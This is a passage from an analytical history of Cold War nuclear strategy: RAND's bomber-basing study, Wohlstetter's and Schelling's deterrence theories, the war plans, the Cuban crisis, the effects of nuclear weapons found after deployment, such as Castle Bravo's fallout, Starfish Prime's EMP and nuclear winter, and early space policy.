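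President Harry Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after a last meeting with his advisers that lasted only a few minutes. By one official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said the United States had no choice.

The committee's advice came three months before the decision and reached the people making it. Lilienthal, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, shared the committee's doubts and argued for them to the end. The committee's technical forecast was also good. It said a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and the first test of the principle took place in under three. It is harder to say whether the committee's political advice was sound. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint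 for a trick or a sign of weakness. If the committee was right about fission bombs, the United States could have deterred an attack without the hydrogen bomb. But it probably could not have prevented the Soviet Union from building one.

### How safe were the bombers?

Brodie had said that the retaliatory force must survive an attack, but not how a particular fleet of aircraft could do so. That work fell largely to the RAND Corporation. The Army Air Forces had started RAND in 1946 as a project within the Douglas Aircraft Company, and it became an independent non-profit organisation two years later. Looking back on its first 50 years, RAND (1996) attributed much of its success to its original terms, which gave staff ready access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to set their own research goals. The access made the Air Force more likely to use RAND's findings, and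 the freedom gave analysts a chance to discover when the Air Force was asking the wrong question.

Both mattered in RAND's study of bomber bases. According to RAND, the Air Staff's questions prompted the work in the summer of 1951, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, had it sped up in 1952. The logician Albert Wohlstetter led the study. The full account is Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*.

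The Air Force's plan for 1956 relied on about 1,600 medium-range B-47s. In peacetime most of them would sit on 30 bases in the United States. When war began they would move to bases overseas, because their targets lay at least 3,300 nautical miles from home and a B-47 could strike only 1,750 miles away without refuelling. Extending that reach to 3,600 miles by refuelling in the air tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. If only cost and range had mattered, bases close to the Soviet Union would have been the obvious choice.

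But a base close to the enemy is also easier for the enemy to attack. The team estimated that a surprise Soviet attack with 120 atomic bombs on bases in the United States could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers on the ground. If the crews had enough warning to fly their aircraft away, the loss would be less than 20%. Overseas bases would rarely get enough warning, and a small number of bombs there could destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack at home.

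A count of weapons can be badly misleading, because an enemy deciding whether to attack would care about how many bombers would survive. The team estimated that adequate warning would leave the United States with at least three times as many bombers after an attack, even if it bought no more aircraft. A large force on exposed bases could even invite an attack, since it would be dangerous if left alone and easy to destroy.

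Wohlstetter and his colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for brief refuelling stops. A campaign that relied on refuelling in the air would cost more than three times as much. They also proposed inexpensive measures, such as letting radar warnings trigger an evacuation automatically and practising the evacuation two or three times a year.

The study most likely hastened and extended a change that the Air Force had already begun. RAND's analysts briefed the study widely in 1953, and in 1958 Wohlstetter wrote that the Air Force had brought many bombers home early in the decade and now used its foreign bases chiefly for refuelling. However, the 1954 report itself acknowledges that the Air Force was already moving towards the recommended system and had adopted refuelling bases for some units. This is still a good result for outside analysts,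 and it came before the force they were studying was complete.

RAND also identified the next problem early. In February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the bombers would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviets might have such missiles by the end of the decade. The Soviets first tested one successfully in August 1957.

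### Striking second

That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. Many Western writers still believed that a major war was almost impossible because both sides had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that to deter an attack, a country must be able to strike back after suffering one, not just own the weapons. He argued that this "strike-second" ability was much harder to achieve than the ability to strike first.

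He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get past the enemy's fighters and missiles;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Because a weapon has to clear every hurdle, moderate risks add up quickly. If it had an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five, its chance of clearing all five would be only about one in three. Wohlstetter's own, more extreme example came from a journalist's suggestion that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a country that had ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

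He also showed how secrecy limited what people outside government could work out. In 1956 Patrick Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had done military analysis during the war, doubted that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Such a bomb was possible, but that was secret at the time, and Blackett's calculations were invalid as a result. Good analysis therefore depended on security clearances as well as talent, and many of the analysts with clearances worked for the armed services.

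Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent time at RAND, asked how two sides with such forces would behave in a crisis. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared the danger of surprise attack to the danger when an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Neither may want to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much whether nuclear weapons can survive an attack. Suppose a country would lose *F* lives if it struck first and *S* if the enemy did, and it puts the probability of an imminent enemy attack at *p*. It would lose *F* for certain by striking first and *pS* on average by waiting, so striking looks better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If striking first would reduce the country's dead from 100 million to 10 million, it looks better whenever the probability of an attack is above one in ten. The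 enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other. But if both forces can survive an attack, striking first saves hardly anyone, *F*/*S* is close to one, and a government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before it struck.

Schelling concluded that weapons that could kill the enemy's population but not destroy his missiles made war less likely, while weapons that could destroy his missiles made it more likely. Many people found this perverse. By Schelling's reasoning, a country that built defences for its cities could alarm its rival.

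Schelling's other main subject was commitment. No one would readily believe that an American president would choose to destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union over West Berlin. His answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". The president could take steps that increased the risk of a war nobody had chosen, and the Soviets might back down rather than share that risk.

### The missile gap and the first integrated war plan

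American politicians were arguing about how many missiles each side had while the strategists were explaining why survival mattered more. Intelligence estimates in the late 1950s projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was about four. Kennedy's administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines anyway, though the Air Force had wanted more missiles.

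The error also weakens Wohlstetter's conclusion that the balance would be precarious in the early 1960s, because that conclusion depended on how many missiles the Soviets had. His reasoning about second strikes did not. With four missiles, the Soviet Union could not have disarmed the United States, though the United States might have come closer to disarming the Soviet Union.

A summary published in February 1959 also changed Wohlstetter's argument. It appeared under the same title in what is now Air & Space Forces Magazine, and used his argument to show that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had specifically warned against confusing deterrence with matching or exceeding the enemy's forces.

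Meanwhile the Air Force and the Navy had been making separate plans to bomb many of the same places. In 1960 President Eisenhower had them combined into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, known as SIOP-62 after the fiscal year it covered. If the whole force had time to prepare, it would deliver about 3,200 nuclear weapons to some 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. American estimates of the death toll were well over 200 million. The plan gave a president almost no way to attack only some of the targets, or to spare China if it had stayed out of the war. Eisenhower approved the plan, though the historian David Alan Rosenberg reports that he told an aide it frightened him.

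SIOP-62 went far beyond what Brodie's theory required, and it was useless for the kind of bargaining that interested Schelling. Kennedy's officials, some of them from RAND, started to revise it within months. By 1962 a new plan let the president hold back attacks on cities or on particular countries. Civilian analysts clearly influenced the options in the plan, but the arsenal already had more than 20,000 weapons.

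A memorandum by Schelling reached Kennedy in July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. As Gavin (2026) describes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling argued that the United States should plan any use of nuclear weapons as "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". A strike's purpose, in his view, was to raise the risk for the Soviets, and destroying the target was incidental. Kennedy read the memorandum over a weekend, and his national security adviser noted that it had made a "deep impression". Paul Nitze, a senior official, objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided that it was better to strike first with everything. Kennedy never had to choose between Schelling's view and Nitze's.

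### Cuba and the agreements around it

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and thirteen days into the crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised in public not to invade Cuba and in private to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Four years earlier, Wohlstetter had criticised the plan to put Jupiter missiles near the Soviet Union. He argued that they would add little to the power to retaliate, because they would be within range of a huge Soviet force, with little warning and a slow launch procedure. His warning was public, early and specific, but the United States deployed the missiles anyway, mainly to reassure its allies. The warning failed because his military analysis did not address that political reason.

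The United States had about 25,500 nuclear weapons that autumn, many times more than the Soviet Union. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) use documents from this crisis and three later ones to argue that the leaders responsible found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure. They add that in at least one crisis, avoiding nuclear war depended on one person's judgement, which no head of state controlled. The best-known incident of this kind took place near Cuba. By one crewman's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American destroyers wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. The Americans did not know that the submarine had one. Schelling had written about risks that neither side fully controls, but he had treated them partly as something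 a government could use.

Several safety measures date from these years, and most drew on analysts' earlier ideas. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion and suggested coded locks for the weapons. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban crisis. Schelling and others had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and Szilard put the idea to Khrushchev in person in 1960. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments signed a hotline agreement in June 1963.

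Ireland raised the idea of a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1958, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until July 1968, when the American stockpile was just past its peak. It commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the five countries that had tested them by 1967 to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has probably done much to limit the number of nuclear states, but it came too late to stop China, which tested its first bomb in 1964.

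The locks and the hotline succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because they cost little and required neither side to give up any weapons. The locks also did not require Soviet consent. The crisis helped too, by persuading leaders that they needed something analysts had already designed.

### Did the strategists change anything?

The historian Bruce Kuklick thinks the strategists changed very little. His *Blind Oracles* (2006), according to a review in the history magazine Origins, argues that their theories often served only to justify policies or excuse them afterwards. Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, and the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions in the 1950s unless they supported a request for more money. Many intellectuals gained government posts under Kennedy, but Kuklick thinks policy got no better. He believes these intellectuals misread the Cuban crisis as a triumph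 for carefully graduated pressure, when Khrushchev had been bluffing, and then tried the same method in Vietnam.

Rosenberg reaches a similar conclusion from the military's own records. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), he describes how presidents gave only general guidance, while the officers of Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, listed targets and calculated how many weapons they needed to be confident of destroying them. As intelligence improved, the lists grew, and longer lists justified more weapons. A plan from late 1948 called for 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, when the United States had only 50 bombs. The process resembles the "hedging circle" that David Collingridge saw in energy planning, with generals in place of power companies. Norris, in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), also gives strategists little role in the arsenal's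 growth. He attributes it to rivalry between the armed services, the belief that superiority would bring security, and an overactive idea of deterrence.

The basing study is the best evidence on the other side. The Air Force asked for it and moved its bombers in the direction it recommended, and the study was not simply a case for a bigger budget. A later example is the work of General Glenn Kent, who spent most of a year in the early 1960s analysing whether the United States could limit the damage from a nuclear attack. He found that the Soviets could overwhelm any defence by adding to their attack, and that this would cost them less than the defence cost. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, credits the study with shifting policy towards a secure second strike, though Kent had some interest in saying so. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did turn against spending heavily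 to protect cities, and by 1968 he was judging whether American forces were adequate by what they could destroy after absorbing a Soviet attack.

These accounts can be reconciled. The analysts had most influence over where the weapons were, how well they would survive and who could fire them, and little over how many there were. Wohlstetter showed the Air Force how to preserve bombers it had already decided to buy, whereas Brodie's remark that numbers would matter relatively little threatened every service's budget. Survival and control were important because an exposed force or an unlocked weapon could have started a war. But good early analysis had almost no effect on the size of the arsenals, which determined how many people a war would kill.

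### Fifteen years, or longer

The political scientist Robert Axelrod estimates that working out the main implications of nuclear weapons took from 1945 to 1960. Joseph Nye, also a political scientist, says the two superpowers took decades to adapt to them. Axelrod's period seems reasonable for the theory as a whole, but the central idea took only six months. Strategists spent the rest of the time on problems that depended on particular equipment. For example, nobody could have calculated the vulnerability of a B-47 base in 1946, because the B-47 did not yet exist. This is roughly the trade-off we would expect from Collingridge's dilemma, except that Brodie's early analysis was general without being wrong.

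More recent critics doubt that the strategists were right even by 1960. Gavin points out that Schelling pursued two conflicting aims. He wanted both sides to feel safe from attack, so that neither would be tempted to strike first, but he also wanted the United States to exploit the fear of war to get its way. Gavin also thinks the theory relied on weak historical examples. Strategists treated the First World War as an accident caused by mobilisation timetables, but most historians now see it as the result of deliberate political choices. Strategists also treated Pearl Harbor as an unexpected attack, but American leaders in 1941 knew that their demands made war with Japan very likely.

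In Gavin's account, the superpowers reduced the danger over Berlin through an implicit political bargain they had reached by 1963. The United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on the city. To reassure the West Germans, the Americans had to remain willing to use nuclear weapons first, the opposite of what stability theorists advised. Gavin grants that fear of a surprise attack was understandable before satellites could watch for one.

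Scholars also still disagree about whether a larger arsenal brings any advantage, even though far more people have studied the question since 1960 than before, with access to archives that Schelling never saw. Preble and Ruiz say that once a country has a force able to survive and retaliate, extra weapons add no security, which is close to what Brodie wrote in 1946. They were answering the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who argued in 2018 that superiority does help a country in a crisis, and other scholars who consider nuclear competition rational. The fact that the superpowers avoided nuclear war does not settle the question, because sound strategy, luck, or leaders more cautious than their strategists could each explain it.

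### The four dates

- **First serious analysis:** February 1946, when Brodie and his colleagues circulated their draft. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 had dealt with deterrence only in wartime.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** RAND, in 1946.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** Truman's decision of 31 January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, nearly four years after Brodie's draft and three months after the General Advisory Committee's objections. Numbers proved easier to reverse, though it took decades. By September 2023 the American stockpile was down to 3,748 warheads, 88% below its peak, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency 2024* (2024). No country that has developed the hydrogen bomb has given it up.
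- **First large harm or crisis:** the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, more than sixteen years after Brodie's draft and four after Wohlstetter's warning about the Jupiters. Fallout from tests had already injured people in 1954.

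## Effects of nuclear weapons discovered after they were deployed

The strategists of the 1950s calculated how many bombers would survive an attack and argued about what each side would do next. They relied on the laboratories and the armed services for the physical effects of the weapons, and those institutions' knowledge had large gaps. Between 1954 and 1983, scientists learned that a hydrogen bomb could injure people more than 100 miles away, that one explosion in space could disable satellites for months, and that smoke from burning cities might cool much of the planet. The United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons before the first discovery and more than 20,000 before the other two.

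### Castle Bravo

The United States tested Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb whose designers had misjudged how its lithium would behave, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of six million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). It was the largest nuclear explosion the United States ever set off.

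The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Neutrons turn the lithium into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes that only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers counted on that part alone. But the fast neutrons from fusion can also break up the other isotope, lithium-7, which produces tritium and releases a neutron that can cause further reactions.

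The yield was not a complete surprise. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that eleven days before the test, Los Alamos told the scientists running it that the device could produce at most 15 megatons. The designers could have set a generous upper limit without suspecting lithium-7 in particular. The scientists used such limits to decide how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved the crews.

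Kunkle and Ristvet blame the harm to the islanders on a different mistake. A bomb that explodes at ground level sucks up pulverised earth and coats it with radioactive material, and this debris later comes down as fallout. After the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, surveys could account for only about 5% of the debris. Several officers concluded that the stratosphere had trapped the rest, and that it would be nearly harmless when it came down. The task force did not treat this theory as proven, and it kept its rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands. But its fallout forecast assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide that ended where the stratosphere began.

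The Bravo test lifted about ten million tons of coral, and its cloud spread to about 100 miles across. Grains up to half a millimetre wide, far too heavy to stay in the stratosphere, fell on Rongelap Atoll. Fallout reached the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours. About 665 islanders on several atolls received excessive doses. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September.

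Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. They cite a 7-megaton test later that spring, which produced a cloud of similar height that was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the testers. But this argument makes the testers look worse, because a bad forecast is a weaker excuse than an unknown nuclear reaction.

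The scientists lacked a measurement of where the debris from the 1952 test had gone, and more calculation with the existing data would not have helped. Months before Bravo, a Navy laboratory had scaled up the fallout from a small ground burst in Nevada, and its map showed the inhabited atolls outside the fallout area. After Bravo, the scientists quickly worked out how to survey fallout by sampling the open sea, and did so at a test on 4 May, nine weeks later. They could probably have done it two years earlier if anyone had thought it urgent to find the missing 95% of the debris. In July 1953, one scientist had reported possible fallout from the top of the 1952 cloud, but the task force considered the matter academic.

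### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Street lights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

The cause was an electromagnetic pulse, or EMP. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976), a review for Los Alamos, includes an explanation by Hoerlin's colleague John Malik. Gamma rays from the explosion hit the air 20 to 40 kilometres up and knock electrons out of its atoms, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths. Because this happens almost simultaneously over a vast area, the layer of air acts like a giant radio transmitter. The pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can exceed 10,000 volts per metre on the ground, where power lines and other long conductors pick it up.

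The electromagnetic pulse from Starfish Prime was far larger than scientists had predicted, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*. The Los Alamos physicist Conrad Longmire worked out the role of the Earth's magnetic field about a year later. The damage in Hawaii was slight. Discover mentions widespread telephone outages, but Malik knew of only one telephone problem, the probable failure of a microwave relay on Kauai. He warned that transistors would be more vulnerable than the vacuum tubes of 1962. A pulse could also cut the links that carry an order to retaliate, and Albert Wohlstetter had listed receiving that order as one of the hurdles to retaliation in 1958.

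The satellites failed because radioactive debris from the explosion gave off fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had suggested in October 1957 that a nuclear explosion could create such a belt, and the United States confirmed it in 1958 with three small explosions over the South Atlantic. Those belts faded within weeks. In a megaton-range test that year, at an altitude of 77 kilometres, only about one in ten million of the electrons were trapped. Starfish Prime exploded five times as high, and about one in twenty of its electrons were trapped. A tenth of those were still there a year later. Hoerlin writes that nobody had expected a belt so intense or so long-lived.

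The electrons ruined solar cells. The British-American satellite Ariel began to fail four days after the test, and two American satellites stopped transmitting within six weeks. Hoerlin counts three damaged satellites, but APS News, the American Physical Society's news magazine, reports damage to at least a third of the 24 then in orbit. Hoerlin also estimates that an astronaut behind thin shielding in a low orbit a week after the test would have received about 50 rads every 90 minutes, compared with NASA's recommended limit for the eyes of 27 rads a year.

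The British astronomer Bernard Lovell had publicly objected to the test in May 1962. He wanted any such experiment to require approval from international scientific unions, and he feared for astronomy more than for satellites. The United States went ahead, but officials acted quickly once satellites began to fail. NASA's administrator, James Webb, persuaded the president's science adviser to keep later tests at lower altitudes, and the government cancelled one planned for 1,300 kilometres. Hoerlin considered this response emotional, because the cancelled explosion would have added less than 1% to the belt. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in space.

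### Why the war planners left out fire

The fires that burned much of Hiroshima in 1945 had already shown that nuclear weapons start fires, yet for half a century American planners calculated the damage from a nuclear attack almost entirely from blast. Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher, asks how that happened in *Whole World on Fire*.

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking up what it hits. If there is enough fuel, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and burns almost everything within it. Lynn Eden writes that a firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", as quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. It would then cover four to 25 times the area damaged by the blast.

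Eden's explanation starts before the Second World War, when American airmen committed themselves to precision bombing. To destroy a particular factory or bridge, they needed to know how much blast pressure would knock it down. They hired specialists to work that out, and after 1945 the same kind of specialists became very good at doing it for nuclear weapons. Fire damage seemed to depend on the weather and on what was inside the buildings, so it attracted little research, which made it look even less predictable compared with blast. This neglect didn't require anyone to conceal anything, because these well-funded professional organisations had decided early on which problem they were solving.

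This omission may have enlarged the arsenal. If Strategic Air Command counted only blast, it overestimated how many weapons each target needed. Eden concludes that the government built far more warheads than its own war plans required.

A sceptical review of *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today* finds no conspiracy to hide the effects of fire, and points out that no reliable way of calculating mass fires existed until the 1980s. That is a good reason for an officer choosing weapons for a target not to rely on a fire that rain might put out, but a weak reason to leave fire out of estimates of how many people a war would kill, because leaving out an uncertain effect amounts to setting it at zero. Planners also came close to including fire in the early 1990s, when better methods were available, but did not, which supports Eden's view that the obstacle was organisational as well as technical.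 Her evidence is almost all American, however, and in *Response to My Critics* she acknowledges that she could not establish what British and Soviet planners did.

### Nuclear winter

Planners who left fires out of their calculations had no reason to estimate the smoke. In 1966 a RAND researcher, E. S. Batten, studied how a nuclear war would affect the weather. He dealt mainly with dust and mentioned that fires might alter local conditions. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences examined the worldwide effects of a nuclear war. It considered dust and the ozone layer but overlooked smoke.

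In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke the fires of a nuclear war would produce and found that it could darken the sky for weeks. *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, had invited Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war, and the two had expected to write mostly about ozone. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then calculated the effect on temperature. Some of them had studied dust storms on Mars. In *Science* in December 1983, they reported that a war of several thousand megatons could reduce sunlight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 °C and −25 °C.

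Livermore, one of the two American weapons laboratories, did its own climate study in August 1983, when a longer version of the TTAPS paper had been circulating privately for months, according to a history reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024).

The mechanism has four steps:

1. Burning cities produce soot.
2. The heat of the fires carries some of it to the upper troposphere or the stratosphere.
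3. Sunlight warms the black particles and the air around them, so they rise further, above the rain that would wash them out.
4. The soot blocks sunlight for years, and the land beneath cools.

A rough calculation shows that the amount of soot strongly affects how much direct sunlight gets through. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 100 million tonnes comes to about 0.4 grams per square metre. A gram of soot absorbs about as much light as a black sheet of five square metres, which gives an optical depth of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e⁻², or about 14%. With 10 million tonnes, the optical depth is 0.2 and about 82% gets through. Scientists could have done this calculation in 1950, but it is harder to estimate how much soot would form and how high it would rise.

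Scientists still disagree about both. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included the warmth of the oceans, and found much milder cooling, which people began to call nuclear autumn. In 2018 a Los Alamos team simulated the fires from a regional war and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to last. A year later Joshua Coupe and colleagues assumed 150 million tonnes of soot from an American-Russian war and again found freezing summers across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls that work a replay of TTAPS with modern climate models. He also cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rising by itself through the stratosphere, which are good evidence for the third step but little evidence of how cities burn.

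Congress asked the National Academies to review the question, and their committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The report proposed four scenarios for future research, ranging from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and criticised earlier studies for assuming arsenals far larger than today's. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much cooling each scenario would cause. Fallout was outside its remit. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for fires and their emissions, and for how people would respond. Scientists know less about what would burn in a city than in a forest. More than forty years after TTAPS, the weakest part of the physical science is fire, which the planners Eden studied had neglected.

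In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war. The secretary-general appointed its members in July 2025. Their report, due in 2027, will be the first UN study of the subject since the 1980s. Scientists outside the panel are also returning to the subject. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a June 2026 workshop in Stockholm.

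Nuclear winter has had little visible effect on American plans. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for the policies he already favoured, deterrence and missile defence. According to defensehub, *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, by three researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argued in 2024 that American security officials were still neglecting the risk. The former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, however, said in 2000 that nuclear winter models had moved him to seek disarmament, though he had several other reasons to want it.

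### Could anyone have known sooner?

In the analysts' defence, nobody could have foreseen some of these effects before there was data on them. The strength of the Starfish belt depended on how jets of debris moved across the magnetic field at an altitude where no one had exploded a large bomb, and the physicist Hans Bethe had warned in 1957 that the results of such tests could not be predicted precisely. Estimating the size of a nuclear winter requires a climate model and a computer able to run it.

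The defence is weaker for the other effects. Physicists could have measured the effect of fast neutrons on lithium-7 in a laboratory. Longmire explained the electromagnetic pulse with physics that was well known in the 1950s, although he might not have thought of it without the puzzling results of the Starfish test. By 1945, the bombing of Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima had provided evidence about mass fires. Crutzen and Birks found the smoke problem within months after a journal asked Crutzen about the atmosphere.

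Scientists investigated many of the dangers of their own experiments. In 1942 they checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Hoerlin describes discussions before the 1958 tests about eye burns and damage to the ozone layer. Each test had a commander who was responsible for any accident. But no one was responsible in the same way for finding out what thousands of weapons would do to the world in a war, and RAND's clients in the Air Force had little reason to pay for that research.

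The table measures each lag from the decision the knowledge would have informed. For effects that matter mainly in a large war, that decision is the first integrated war plan of 1960. The weapon counts are official American year-end figures. By unofficial estimates, the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 weapons of its own in 1983.

| Effect | Understood | US weapons | Decision | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
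| Lithium-7 as a fuel | 1954 | 1,703 | Firing Bravo, 1954 | Under a year |
| Heavy fallout over 100 miles away | 1954 | 1,703 | Developing the hydrogen bomb, 1950 | 4 years |
| Electromagnetic pulse at full strength | About 1963 | 28,133 | War plan, 1960 | About 3 years |
| Long-lived radiation belt | 1962 (predicted in outline in 1957) | 25,540 | Firing Starfish Prime, 1962 | Under a year |
| Mass fire | 1980s | About 23,000 | War plan, 1960 | More than 20 years |
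| Nuclear winter | 1982–83, size still disputed | 23,305 | War plan, 1960 | 22 to 23 years |

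## Spaceflight: satellites, the Moon and orbital debris, 1946 to 2026

Strategic thinking about space grew before anyone reached the Moon, as we would expect from Cotton-Barratt's analogy. In 1946 it amounted to a few military engineering studies. By July 1969 the United Nations had a permanent committee on outer space, scientists had an international body that set rules on contamination, and a treaty forbade states to claim the Moon or put nuclear weapons in orbit. But NASA, the American space agency, botched the quarantine meant to protect the Earth from any lunar microbes, and almost nobody had studied the debris that now threatens satellites. The stakes were the risk of a surprise nuclear attack, the small chance of a catastrophic infection, and whether people could go on using the most valuable orbits.

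### The first satellite studies

A Navy committee recommended a satellite programme in October 1945, according to *U.S. satellite proposals, 1945-49*. General Curtis LeMay, who directed research for the Army Air Forces, did not want to leave the subject to the Navy and gave RAND three weeks to produce its own study. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) was ready two days before the two services met to compare their work. It dealt mainly with engineering, but RAND's engineers also ruled out satellites as weapons carriers and suggested using them for weather forecasting, reconnaissance and relaying messages, according to Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*. Armed forces now use satellites for all three.

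Nine months later James Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, predicted that the world would regard the first nation to achieve much in space as the leader in military and scientific technique. More than ten years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he asked his readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" that Americans would feel if another country launched a satellite first.

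In March 1948 a panel of civilian scientists advised the Defense Department that a satellite was clearly feasible but that neither service had found a use worth the cost. The department put off building one, ended the Navy's work for several years and left further study to RAND. In 1949 RAND held a conference on the likely political and psychological effects of satellites, which Bernard Brodie attended. By the early 1950s RAND's analysts agreed that the most valuable use of a satellite would be to observe the Soviet Union, whose secrecy made it hard to tell whether an attack was coming.

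### The right to fly overhead

Observing other countries from above raised a legal problem, because each state controls the airspace over its territory and foreign aircraft need permission to enter it. In January 1956 the US Air Force began releasing 516 balloons with cameras to drift across the Soviet Union. The balloons plainly broke this rule, and President Eisenhower cancelled the programme within weeks after strong Soviet protests. A satellite cannot steer around a country as an aircraft can, because the Earth turns beneath its orbit.

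In October 1950, the RAND analyst Paul Kecskemeti wrote a paper on how Soviet leaders might react to an orbiting camera, which Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* summarises. He expected them to see it as a serious threat, and thought they might retaliate by threatening countries that hosted American bases. He therefore argued that the United States needed to establish a legal right to overfly other countries before it sent up any cameras. He suggested starting with a small "experimental" satellite over the equator, which would carry no camera and stay well south of the Soviet Union.

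The government adopted much the same plan less than five years later. In February 1955 a panel on surprise attack under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space" for the military satellites that would follow. Hall does not show whether the panel got the idea from Kecskemeti. The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) turned the recommendation into policy, and Eisenhower approved it on 27 May. The legal reasoning went roughly as follows:

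1. No treaty said how high a country's airspace extended, and the government's preliminary studies found no legal obstacle to launching a satellite.
2. States make customary law partly by what they do openly and what others accept. If a satellite crossed many countries and none protested, that would be evidence that space was open to all, like the high seas.
3. Asking for permission would concede that a country could refuse it. The policy therefore ruled out any action that implied a need for prior consent.
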